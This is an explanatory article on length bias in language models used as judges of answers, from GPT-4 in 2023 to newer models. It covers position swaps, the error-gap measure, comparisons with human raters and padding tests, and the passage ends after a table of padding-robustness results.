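# Length bias in GPT-4 as a judge of answers: how to test for it and correct it

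## How GPT-4 judges answers, and what counts as length bias

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. The judge may choose the longer of two answers even when the extra text makes it no better, which researchers call length bias or, more often, verbosity bias. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compared two travel posts about Hawaii. Vicuna, a small open model, had written both from the same request for an engaging blog post with cultural experiences and must-see attractions. GPT-4 praised both posts but chose the second, saying it was "more detailed" and covered a wider range of experiences.

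That verdict alone does not show that GPT-4 made an error. The request was for experiences and attractions, so a post with more of them may well be better. Saito and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their first experiment, in which GPT-4 compared answers from a pool of 100 for each of three writing prompts and tended to choose the longer one. The longer answers could have been better, and nobody had established which answer in each pair should have won.

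### What the judge reads and returns

A judge is a language model that scores answers or chooses between them. In a pairwise comparison, it receives one block of text containing an instruction, the user's question, answer A and answer B. The instruction in the Hawaii example comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of the method. The instruction lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to weigh, and includes a warning not to let length influence the verdict. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with A, B, or C for a tie. It isn't told which model wrote which answer, and it has nothing to check the facts against unless the evaluator adds a reference solution to the prompt, as Zheng and colleagues propose for mathematics.

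*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes evaluators with two options (one answer or the other), three (which adds a tie), and four (which separates ties between two good answers from ties between two bad ones). If two answers are equally good and the judge can't call a tie, it must pick one, and any preference for length will lead it to pick the longer answer.

In single-answer grading, the judge reads one question and one answer and returns a score, from 1 to 10 in Zheng and colleagues' version. This takes fewer judgments than comparing pairs when there are many models. Six models make 15 pairs, so a set of 80 questions needs 1,200 comparisons but only 480 grades. However, a grade can miss a small difference between two answers, and grades are likely to shift when the evaluator changes the judge model. An evaluator can turn grades into comparisons by treating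 the answer with the higher score as the winner. On opening questions, with GPT-4 as judge, grading and direct comparison gave the same winner in 97% of the cases where neither gave a tie.

### From verdicts to a win rate

A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer to a fixed opponent's. For instance, on one early test set of 805 questions, GPT-4 compared every new model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

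A model's win rate depends on how ties are counted. Suppose the judge compares a new model's answers with an old model's on 100 questions, and the new model wins 50, ties 20 and loses 30. Its win rate is 50% if ties count only toward the total, 62.5% if they are left out, and 60% if each counts as half a win. If the new model then writes longer answers that are no better, and the judge turns all 20 ties into wins because of the added length, its win rate rises to 70% by all three methods.

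Judges also favor an answer for its position in the prompt, which is unrelated to length but can be mistaken for length bias. Zheng and colleagues tested this on pairs of very similar answers, made by giving each question to GPT-3.5 twice. When the two answers were swapped, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, favored whichever came first in 30%, and favored whichever came second in 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. The test was hard, since people could not always tell the answers apart either.

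One of their printed examples is directly relevant to the Hawaii verdict. GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, once in each order, and both times it called whichever answer came first "more detailed". These descriptions contradict each other, so the reason a judge writes down is poor evidence of what drove its choice. We therefore can't measure length bias by counting how often judges mention detail.

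The usual remedy is the position swap. The evaluator submits each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and records a win only if the same answer wins both times; a split counts as a tie. Saito and colleagues did this too. Putting the answers in random order requires only one submission per pair. The effect of position then evens out over many pairs, but it may still affect any single verdict. Without either precaution, if the longer answer comes first in most pairs, a judge that favors the first answer will look like one that favors length.

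By 2026, position bias had shrunk, though not in every model. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured how many more verdicts change when the answers swap places than when the same prompt is repeated. The difference was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five language models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two models from 2024. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found a wider spread among 21 judges. If a judge sees every pair in both orders and has no position bias, each position should win half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the bill, but skipping it is hard to justify when the judge hasn't been tested for position bias.

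### Why GPT-4, and which models judge now

GPT-4 became the standard judge in 2023 mainly because Zheng and colleagues found that it agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time. They had six models answer the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench, a test set they wrote, and collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters in 85% of cases, while two human raters agreed with each other in 81%. GPT-4 was also cheaper. Saito and colleagues estimated that a verdict from it cost about 5 cents, a fifteenth of the cost of a human verdict.

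The 85% leaves out ties. With ties included, and with split verdicts counted as ties, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed in 66% of cases and two human raters in 63%. Guessing would give 50% in the first count and 33% in the second. Norman and colleagues make a related complaint with Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

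They report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance alone does not seem to explain so large a drop. With 85% agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa would be 0.70; with 66% and 33%, it would be 0.49. Their kappa most likely counts ties, which the 85% figure leaves out. Either way, the 85% figure somewhat overstates how well the judge agrees with people, and it rests partly on easy pairs. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% when two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. A modest bias toward longer answers would cause most of its errors on the close pairs, and a high average could hide them.

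Newer models have since replaced GPT-4 in research on judging. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. *JudgeProfile* (2026) covers 21 judges from families such as Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and Kimi. Some evaluators train a smaller model specially for judging. Others have begun to use typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. A typical 2026 language model costs 37 times as much per verdict as a typed decision model. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) found that five of 14 typed decision models were statistically indistinguishable on ordinary comparisons from GPT-5.6 run without reasoning.

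*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. OpenAI models were the judge in 67% of them, and the most common single judge was GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, at 25%. Older findings about GPT-4 and related models are therefore still relevant to many of the results people read now.

### What extra length can contain

Whether a judge should reward a longer answer depends on what the extra text contains. For example, a user might ask how long to boil an egg for a hard yolk. A focused answer is "Ten to twelve minutes in boiling water." Here are four ways to lengthen it by about the same amount.

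| Kind of extra text | Sentence added to the focused answer |
|---|---|
| Relevant new content | "Use the full twelve for a large egg straight from the fridge." |
| Padding | "In other words, boil it for ten to twelve minutes until it is hard." |
| Off-topic detail | "The colour of an egg's shell depends on the breed of the hen." |
| False or unsupported specifics | "A trial with 4,000 eggs put the ideal time at 11 minutes 20 seconds." |

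Only the sentence about large, cold eggs should raise the score, because it helps the reader do what they asked about. The padded answer takes longer to read and adds no information. The remark about shells is true but doesn't answer the question. The trial is the worst addition and perhaps the most likely to raise a judge's score, because it gives an exact number and cites a study that nobody ran. A judge that checks for "level of detail" could credit the shells and the trial as readily as the useful sentence.

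Real answers mix all of these, and how to classify each part depends on the request. The second Hawaii post mentions the Polynesian Cultural Center on Oahu, which is relevant because the user wanted cultural experiences. It also describes a visit that never took place. That is acceptable in creative writing, but an invented patient in a medical answer would be a serious fault.

Judges can sometimes tell filler from useful detail. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares verdicts on answers padded with filler and on answers cut short, where the longer version is more complete. Every judge preferred the complete answer to the truncated one in at least 88% of cases. When the extra text was filler, three judges leaned towards the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter one. In a test that used only the truncated pairs, all of the judges would have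 appeared biased towards length, even though the longer answer was the right choice.

### When a preference becomes a bias

A length preference is a tendency to choose the longer answer, whether or not it is better. It becomes a length bias when it leads to verdicts that are wrong by some stated standard. Published definitions differ a little on what counts as wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe a judge that favors longer answers even when they are less clear or less accurate than shorter ones. Saito and colleagues also include cases where the two answers are equally good and the verdict should have been a tie.

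An evaluator can measure a preference for longer answers from the verdicts and word counts alone. Norman and colleagues, for example, report the correlation between length difference and verdict, which they call verbosity bias. But if longer answers in a test set are usually better, even a perfect judge will show a positive correlation. To show bias, the evaluator needs a way to determine, independently of the judge, which answer should have won. Researchers have used human labels, known correct answers, and edits that add words but no content.

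With human labels, the evaluator checks whether the judge chose the longer answer in pairs where people chose the shorter one. But people like long answers too, so a judge with the same preference will agree with them and pass. This was acceptable for Saito and colleagues because they wanted to know whether GPT-4 could stand in for human raters when developers train a model, and a shared preference doesn't make GPT-4 a worse match for those raters. The test is less suitable for finding out whether the answers are any good.

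JudgeBench avoids that problem by labelling 350 pairs of answers for objective correctness on tasks such as mathematics and coding, so a judge that picks a long wrong answer over a short right one has clearly made a mistake. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a blog post about Hawaii, have no correct answer to check against, and a judge's agreement with human labels is a poor guide to its accuracy on tasks that do. In Subramanian's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 without reasoning matched the human labels of MT-Bench 82.6% and 83.1% of the time, but scored 70.1% and 84.4% on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues found the same pattern across 21 judges, which all scored between 79% and 85% on the human labels but ranged from 65% to 96% on JudgeBench. The best of them agreed with people about as often as GPT-4 had in 2023, perhaps only because people disagree with one another, which limits how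 often any judge can match them.

An evaluator can test for length bias without a label saying which answer is better. The evaluator lengthens an answer without adding information, then asks the judge to compare the two versions, as in the repetitive-list test of Zheng and colleagues. Since the original is at least as good, a vote for the longer version is an error. Lukassen and colleagues start with pairs in which one answer is already better, then pad the worse answer in one run and the better answer in another. Only the second run can detect a judge that penalizes padding so heavily that it rejects the better answer.

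When editing answers to test for length bias, it is hard to change the length and nothing else. Repeating a point, for example, also makes an answer clumsier, and a judge may react to that. The padding in these tests is also artificial (GPT-4-Turbo wrote it for the pairs that Lukassen and colleagues used), so a judge that spots it every time may still favor answers with the smoother padding that chatbots produce unprompted.

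## Comparing the judge's preference for length with that of human raters

People often prefer the longer of two answers, so a judge that does the same may only be matching them. To test whether the judge favours length more than people do, an evaluator takes pairs that people have already labelled and groups them by whether people chose the longer or the shorter answer. The judge compares every pair, ideally in both orders, and the evaluator counts how often the judge disagrees with the human label in each group. If the judge disagrees much more often where people chose the shorter answer, it has a length bias relative to human raters.

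### The error gap

Suppose people have labelled 200 pairs of answers, choosing the longer answer in 120 and the shorter in 80. A judge disagrees with them on 12 of the 120 and 32 of the 80. It agrees with people on 156 pairs overall, or 78%, but its error rate is 10% where people chose the longer answer and 40% where they chose the shorter. In 2023, Saito and colleagues proposed this difference, 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, as a measure of bias. We can call it the "error gap".

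They number the two answers in a pair 0 and 1. Y is the number of the answer the human chose, Y′ the number of the judge's choice, and S the number of the longer answer. So the human chose the longer answer when S = Y and the shorter when S = 1 − Y, and the judge is wrong when Y′ = 1 − Y. The error gap is

P(Y′ = 1 − Y | S = 1 − Y) − P(Y′ = 1 − Y | S = Y)

This is the judge's error rate where people chose the shorter answer, minus its error rate where they chose the longer one. A positive value points to a bias toward long answers, and a negative value to a bias toward short ones.

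The idea comes from research on fairness, where a classifier has "accuracy parity" if it is equally accurate for two groups of people. Saito and colleagues did not borrow the stricter rule that a classifier must choose both groups equally often. They point out that an answer's length, unlike a person's race or gender, can be a proper reason to choose it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which covers judges that look at images as well as text, later used the same measure but subtracted accuracies instead of error rates, which gives the same number.

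The error gap is easy to confuse with a simpler figure, which is how much more often the judge chooses the longer answer than people do. In the example, the judge chooses it in 70% of pairs and people in 60%. The table compares that judge with two other invented ones, each with 44 errors on the same 200 pairs.

| Judge | Errors where people chose the longer answer (120 pairs) | Errors where people chose the shorter answer (80 pairs) | How often it chooses the longer answer | Error gap |
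|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans toward length | 12 | 32 | 70% | 0.30 |
| Chooses longer answers as often as people do | 22 | 22 | 60% | 0.09 |
| Errs at about the same rate in both groups | 26 | 18 | 56% | 0.01 |

People chose the longer answer in most pairs, so a judge whose errors have nothing to do with length will make most of its errors by choosing the shorter answer. It will therefore choose longer answers less often than people do. A judge that chooses longer answers as often as people do makes as many errors in favor of length as against it, 22 of each in the second row. But 22 errors are a larger share of the 80 pairs where people chose the shorter answer than of the 120 where they chose the longer one, so the error gap is still positive. A small positive gap therefore doesn't prove that the judge favors length more than people do.

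Cohen's kappa is the same for all three judges. If the answers appear in random order, A and B each win about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.56. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it doesn't reflect which pairs the judge gets wrong.

Estimating the error gap precisely takes a fair number of pairs. With 200 pairs, a 95% confidence interval around a gap of 0.30 runs from about 0.18 to 0.42. It is this wide mainly because one of the groups has only 80 pairs. The formula also doesn't account for ties. An evaluator who judges each pair in both orders has to decide whether a split verdict counts as an error, as half an error or not at all, and should report which.

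### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 against human labels

Saito and colleagues' first experiment used no human labels. Vicuna-7B answered three requests 100 times each: the Hawaii blog post, an email to a professor about a paper, and a blog post comparing smartphones. The researchers scored each of GPT-4's verdicts as 1, 0 or −1 and plotted the scores against the difference in word count.

GPT-4's preference for an answer grew with the answer's relative length, and when one answer was much longer, GPT-4 almost always chose it. The curve of preference against relative length was smooth for the Hawaii post and the email. For the smartphone post, verdicts varied widely when the answers were close in length. Because the curves differed, the researchers warned that it would be hard to correct a verdict for length afterwards without knowing the curve for that request.

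Saito and colleagues used creative writing partly because answers in other categories varied too little in length, and partly because GPT-4 judged those categories poorly. In creative writing, the longer answer may simply be better, so the curves can't prove a bias.

They therefore used HH-RLHF, a public collection of paired conversations between people and an AI assistant, with a human's choice recorded for each pair. GPT-4 read both conversations and judged which assistant had been more helpful. It usually agreed with the human when they had chosen the longer answer, but often disagreed when they had chosen the shorter one. The error gap was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. With GPT-4's gap, a judge that disagreed with 15% of the labels favoring longer answers would disagree with about 48% of those favoring shorter ones, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

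GPT-4 was the better of the two judges, but its lead was much smaller than the one Zheng and colleagues found when they padded lists with repeated items. Saito and colleagues suggest that both models may have learned from their training data to choose the longer answer. Raters in HH-RLHF tended to choose longer answers, and if people did the same in the data used to train the models, this rule would have been a useful shortcut.

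The researchers acknowledge that the formula accounts for which answer is longer but not by how much. A judge could be accurate when lengths differ greatly and inaccurate when they are close, and if this happened equally in both groups, the gap would be near zero. They recommend plotting agreement against the difference in length as well as reporting the gap. They also acknowledge that the HH-RLHF result combines many questions, so it can't show how GPT-4 behaves on any one of them. The three-request experiment can show behavior on a single question, but it has no labels.

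They don't mention that mistakes in the human labels can also create a gap, even when the judge has no bias. If the longer answer really is better in 140 of 200 pairs, and a rater picks the wrong answer one time in ten, at random, the rater will choose the longer answer in 132 pairs, 6 of them by mistake, and the shorter answer in 68, 14 of them by mistake. A judge that never errs would disagree with this rater on 6 of the 132 and 14 of the 68, which gives an error gap of 0.16.

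HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so some of GPT-4's gap of 0.328 could come from random mistakes by the human raters. Random error probably doesn't explain GPT-3.5's larger gap, since random errors by the judge would make the gap smaller. Using several labels per pair would reduce the problem, because a majority of raters makes fewer random mistakes than a single rater.

### People like long answers too

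In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared several kinds of rater on the same answers. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, and others had factual, spelling or grammatical errors. Every version came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. The raters were 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, GPT-4 and Claude-1. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

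All four groups leaned toward longer answers, GPT-4 the most and the experts the least. Wu and Aji treated each version of the answer as a player and turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
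| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

GPT-4's ratings imply that the long correct answer would beat the short correct one about 90% of the time, compared with about 68% for the experts' ratings. The experts rated the short correct answer and the long answer with several minor errors equally, while GPT-4 rated the flawed one 110 points higher. In some comparisons, GPT-4 identified major errors in an answer and still chose it over a short correct one.

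Some of this preference was legitimate, because the instructions asked raters to consider the level of detail, and a 100-word answer can include more detail than a 50-word one. When Wu and Aji asked about helpfulness alone, the experts rated the long correct answer 229 points above the short one, and GPT-4 rated it 375 points above. When they asked about accuracy alone, the gap was 140 points for the experts and 42 for GPT-4. GPT-4's preference for length therefore seems to have come mostly from how it judged helpfulness.

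The crowd workers' ratings raise doubts about using human labels as the standard. They rated the long answer with several major errors above the short correct one. The printed example of a major error advises drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. An evaluator using these labels would often mark down a judge for preferring the short, correct answer.

The different kinds of rater also disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa was 0.08 between the crowd workers and the experts and 0.09 between GPT-4 and the experts, barely better than chance. It was 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1. These figures include ties, which the human raters gave far more often than the models did, and several of the answers were hard to tell apart in quality. Even so, an error gap measured against crowd workers could be quite different from one measured against experts.

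In other settings, GPT-4 favored longer answers no more than people did. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, collected 21,690 comparisons of answers in ten Indian languages. Three native speakers judged each pair, and so did GPT-4-32K, a version of GPT-4 that can read longer texts. The human raters favored longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one around 60% of the time.

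The preference for longer answers weakened once the difference in length passed 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspect that very long answers often contained gibberish, since many models write these languages badly. If they are right, length was a sign of poor quality in those pairs, and both GPT-4 and the human raters responded to it.

*PARIKSHA* compares how often each rater chose the longer answer, rather than the error gap. GPT-4 could choose the longer answer as often as people do and still disagree with them on many pairs. When the human raters found invented content in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for the humans. A judge that rarely calls a tie has more opportunities to choose an answer for its length.

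### Whether people are the right standard

The choice of standard depends on what the judge is for. Saito and colleagues wanted a substitute for human raters, so they treated any departure from the human labels as an error, even if the judge was right about the answers. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) similarly argues that evaluators should correct judges relative to human preferences, not in absolute terms. If people and a judge both value detail, removing the judge's preference for it would make the two agree less.

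Several researchers define a judge's bias by comparison with human preferences. In a small study of formatting, *Judging the Judges* defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers do not share. Across 30 pairs, its two annotators chose the version with headings and bullet points 57% of the time, and four of the five judges preferred that version much more strongly. With so few human judgments, the 57% figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way. Detecting a difference of 5 or 10 points in length preference would require a much larger sample.

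But agreement with people is a weak goal if the judge is meant to identify correct or useful answers, because human raters get tired and skim. The crowd workers would have rated the coffee advice highly. *Play Favorites* (2025) studies whether judges favor their own answers, and also finds that their ratings rise with length. It acknowledges that human scores may be an imperfect measure of quality and that a model's scores could be more accurate.

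For most evaluations, labels from people who had the time and knowledge to check the answers are a better standard than many quick votes. The experts in Wu and Aji's test also tended to prefer longer answers, but they were much harsher on long answers with serious errors. If a question has a checkable answer, the evaluator can check it instead of relying on anyone's preference.

### Summaries, where GPT-4 favored the shorter text

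Saito and colleagues kept the sign in their formula because GPT-4 had shown the opposite preference in an earlier study of news summaries. In that study, *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023), Huang, Laban and colleagues asked GPT-4 to assess summaries of ten articles about the same event. It assessed faithfulness, meaning whether a summary matched the articles, and coverage, meaning how many of the articles' differing answers the summary included. Each original summary had an extended version with more words but the same content.

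When GPT-4 graded one summary at a time, it preferred the original on faithfulness in 41% of cases and the extended version in 21%. On coverage, the figures were 53% and 16%. When it saw both versions together, neither won in more than about 1% of cases.

Huang and colleagues count the preference for short summaries as a verbosity bias, since an extra sentence that adds nothing shouldn't change how much a summary covers. Preferring the shorter version is a milder fault than preferring the padded one, because padding wastes the reader's time. GPT-4 also erred in the 16% to 21% of cases where it graded the extended version higher. The two preferences partly cancel in an average, so a judge can look neutral even when length affects more than half of its grades.

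Nobody labelled these pairs, so they can't be used to calculate an error gap, but they do show that a finding about chat answers may not carry over to another task. One likely reason is that the instructions differ. A judge of chat answers is usually told to reward detail, whereas Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check a summary against its sources, and every added sentence gives it more to check. That doesn't explain why the preference almost vanished when GPT-4 was given the two versions side by side. It may have detected that they had the same content.

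### Is the bias almost gone in newer judges?

In June 2026, Norman and colleagues reported a much more reassuring result. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and calculated the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlations ranged from 0.0004 for Minimax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers concluded that evaluators who use standard pairwise instructions no longer need to treat length bias as a main concern.

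These numbers may be misleading. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the appendix doesn't explain how the researchers matched lengths to verdicts after the swap. If a judge chose the same answer both times, and that answer was 100 words longer than the other, failing to swap the lengths along with the answers would record one of the two verdicts as a preference for the shorter answer.

| Order | Verdict | Length difference, updated after the swap (first minus second) | Length difference, left as it was |
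|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer first | First wins | +100 | +100 |
| Longer answer second | Second wins | −100 | +100 |

With the updated differences, a positive number goes with a win for the first answer and a negative number with a win for the second, so the correlation shows the preference. If the researchers left the differences unchanged, +100 would go once with a win for the first answer and once with a win for the second, and the two rows would cancel. This would happen for every pair on which the judge was consistent, however much it favored length. It would also happen if the researchers updated the lengths but translated the verdicts back to the original order.

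We can't tell from the paper whether they made this mistake, but the correlations are suspiciously small. Their MT-Bench set has 2,391 pairs, and in a sample of that size the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.02, twice the largest value they found. Even if the judges had no length preference, some of the correlations should have been larger by chance. The judges all saw the same pairs, though, so their results would tend to move together, and one lucky sample could have kept them all low. The cancelling error would also produce values this close to zero, because only the pairs on which a judge changed its verdict after the swap would still affect the total.

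The paper also omits the correlation between length and the human labels, so readers can't tell whether the judges preferred longer answers more or less than people did. The 21 judges each agreed with between 79% and 85% of the human choices. If people had preferred longer answers on MT-Bench, as they did in HH-RLHF, *PARIKSHA* and Wu and Aji's test, judges that agreed with them this often should have shown some of the same preference. The reported values can be right only if the human raters on MT-Bench had almost no preference for length, or if every judge's errors happened to offset that preference.

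Norman and colleagues write that length explained 20% to 40% of the variance in 2023, and they describe the result as a drop from that level. They cite Wu and Aji for the earlier studies, but Wu and Aji's main results are Elo ratings and counts of choices. A share of variance and a correlation are also on different scales, so a factor that explains 20% of the variance has a correlation of about 0.45. The comparison with 2023 therefore doesn't measure how far the bias has fallen.

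They used only one set of instructions and one measure of length bias, and tested only English text. They also switched off or limited reasoning in the models that normally reason before answering, so the judges may behave differently in ordinary use. They explicitly warn against taking the result as proof that the problem is solved.

Their kappa of about 0.48 is also a reason for caution. If it counts ties and chance agreement is one third, it corresponds to about 65% agreement over all pairs. A length bias could explain many of the disagreements in the remaining third.

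Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict. Anyone could then recompute the correlation with each length matched to the right answer, and use the human labels to calculate the error gap.

### Newer tests with human labels

Two more recent studies compared people and judges on the same answers and found that the judges preferred longer answers more strongly than people did. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tested spoken conversations with AI systems, found that language-model judges favored longer responses by 17.3 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for human raters.

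*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. A human annotator chose the better answer, or called a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve language models judged the pairs on the same criteria, seeing the answers in both orders. On average, the models chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, while people chose it in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve models chose it more often than people did. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025.

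Four of the twelve judges also appear in the study by Norman and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini. All but two of the judges in *PRIMEAPE* favored length more than humans did, so at least two of these four must have done so. The studies use different questions and answers, so their results don't contradict each other, but the *PRIMEAPE* result makes it harder to accept that length hardly matters to any of the four.

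A difference as small as 4.7 points can go with a large error gap. In the earlier example of 200 pairs, people chose the longer answer 120 times. A judge that disagrees with them on 25 of those pairs and on 35 of the other 80 chooses the longer answer in 65% of all pairs, only 5 points more than people do. But its error rates are 21% and 44%, a gap of 0.23. *PRIMEAPE*'s judges often disagreed with people, and the five best had an average kappa of 0.28 with the human labels.

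The average also hides how the difference between the judges and people varies with the gap in length, as Saito and colleagues warned a single number would. On overall quality, when the lengths of the two answers differed by less than 25%, the judges chose the longer one 0.2 points less often than people did. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, they chose it 9.1 points more often. Length bias may therefore matter little to an evaluator comparing two models that write at similar length, but someone comparing a model that writes short answers with one that writes long answers should check for it.

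The excess preference for length also depended on the question the judges answered. It was largest, at 6.5 points, when they decided which answer sounded more human, and smallest, at 1.4 points, when they decided which one did what the user asked.

Results also varied by language. In English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, the judges chose the longer answer 7.5 to 8.9 points more often than people did. In Hindi they chose it 2.8 points less often, but this may not reflect a bias toward shorter answers. The Hindi annotators favored length especially strongly, and three of the judges often failed to give a usable verdict and agreed poorly with people when they did. Random errors pull a judge's figure below that of raters who favor length, as with the third judge in the earlier table. When Mikhailov and colleagues left those three judges out, the difference was +0.4 points.

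One annotator labeled each pair in *PRIMEAPE* and a second person reviewed the label, so the human labels contain some random mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues also point out that length and content vary together in their pairs. An answer twice as long as the other usually contains more information, and the judges may have valued that information more than the annotators did. To separate the effect of length from that of content, a researcher has to add words to an answer without adding information.

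## Testing the judge with answers padded by repetition

In unedited pairs, the shorter answer can also be the better one. The blog post *Exploring Biases in GPT-4o, Claude, and Qwen2.5 Judgements* (2025) reports 882 comparisons of plotting code, in which each of three judges chose the longer answer only about 15% to 20% of the time. The judges may have been right to reject the longer answers, rather than strongly biased toward short ones. The instructions had asked for only code, and the judges had a model solution to compare against. In the post's printed example, the user wants a chart's bars placed side by side, and the longer answer also changes the colors, the labels and the theme.

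A padding test avoids this problem by having the judge compare an answer with a version lengthened by repetition. The repetition adds no information, so a vote for the longer version is an error.

### How to run the test

1. Choose answers to the kind of question the judge will face in use.
2. Lengthen each answer without adding content.
3. Read the two versions side by side. Discard the pair if the edit added a fact, removed one, corrected a mistake or changed the tone.
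4. Have the judge compare the two versions in both orders, with the option of a tie.
5. Count the pairs in which the padded version wins both times, those in which the original wins both times, and those that end in a tie or a split.

There are two common ways to lengthen an answer. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses a program that copies sentences from the answer and adds them at the end. This is free, works in any language and can't introduce a new fact, but the copied sentences are easy to spot. The other way is to have a language model repeat the content in different words. This padding reads more naturally, but the model may add new information or accidentally improve the answer.

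Someone has to check that the padding hasn't changed the quality of the answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had a model add a few explanatory or linking phrases to each answer, then used human ratings to confirm that the quality had stayed the same. If the test pads wrong answers, the evaluator should also check that they are still wrong. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, checked a sample of answers that a model had rewritten to trigger three kinds of bias. The share of supposedly wrong answers that matched the right one was 6.6% before the rewriting and 8.5% after.

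The three counts in the last step are more informative than a single failure rate. Suppose two judges each vote for the padded version in 10 of 100 pairs, a 10% failure rate. The first votes for the original in the other 90, so it penalizes padding. The second calls the other 90 ties, so it seems to ignore padding apart from its 10 errors.

If the judge can't declare a tie, it will pick the padded version about half the time even if it has no preference for length, so only the excess over half suggests that it prefers longer answers.

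### The repetitive-list test

Zheng and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. They took 23 answers from MT-Bench that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the new list in front of the old one. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer better than the original.

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers, and GPT-4 on 8.7%. As a control, Zheng and colleagues gave the judges pairs of identical answers, and all three always returned a tie. The judges could therefore call a tie, so something about the doubled lists led them to pick a winner.

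GPT-4's failure rate of 8.7% is two failures in 23 answers, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 28%. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23, for an interval of about 72% to 99%. GPT-4 was clearly better than the other two at this task, but the sample is too small to estimate its failure rate precisely.

The result is also a poor guide to how GPT-4 treats ordinary long answers. A doubled list looks like a malfunction, and the clean version is right next to it. Chatbots usually pad in other ways, such as by restating the question, adding general advice or closing with a summary. GPT-4 may be more likely to favor answers padded in these ways. It had a sizeable error gap on the conversations that Saito and colleagues used, and in Wu and Aji's test it favored long answers more than the experts did.

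Failing the test with doubled lists is more informative than passing it, because a judge that prefers answers with such obvious repetition will probably prefer answers with subtler padding too.

### Padding the worse of two answers

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a larger test with a different comparison, as part of CALM, a framework that tests judges for 12 kinds of bias. They took 500 questions from two mathematics collections and one school science collection. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers to each question, one fairly good and the other lower in quality but with complete reasoning. It then lengthened the worse answer, and was told not to add anything beyond the scope of the original.

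Each judge compared the two original answers, then compared them again with the worse one lengthened. The "robustness rate" is the share of pairs on which the verdict stayed the same. Judges sometimes change a verdict even when the answers are the same, so Ye and colleagues also repeated the original comparison and called the share of unchanged verdicts the "consistency rate". The difference between the two rates is the effect of the padding.

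| Judge | Same verdict after padding | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 99.8% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.2% | 99.9% | 4.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 99.0% | 7.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.7% | 97.0% | 8.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.0% | 99.8% | 9.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 88.4% | 99.4% | 11.0 |

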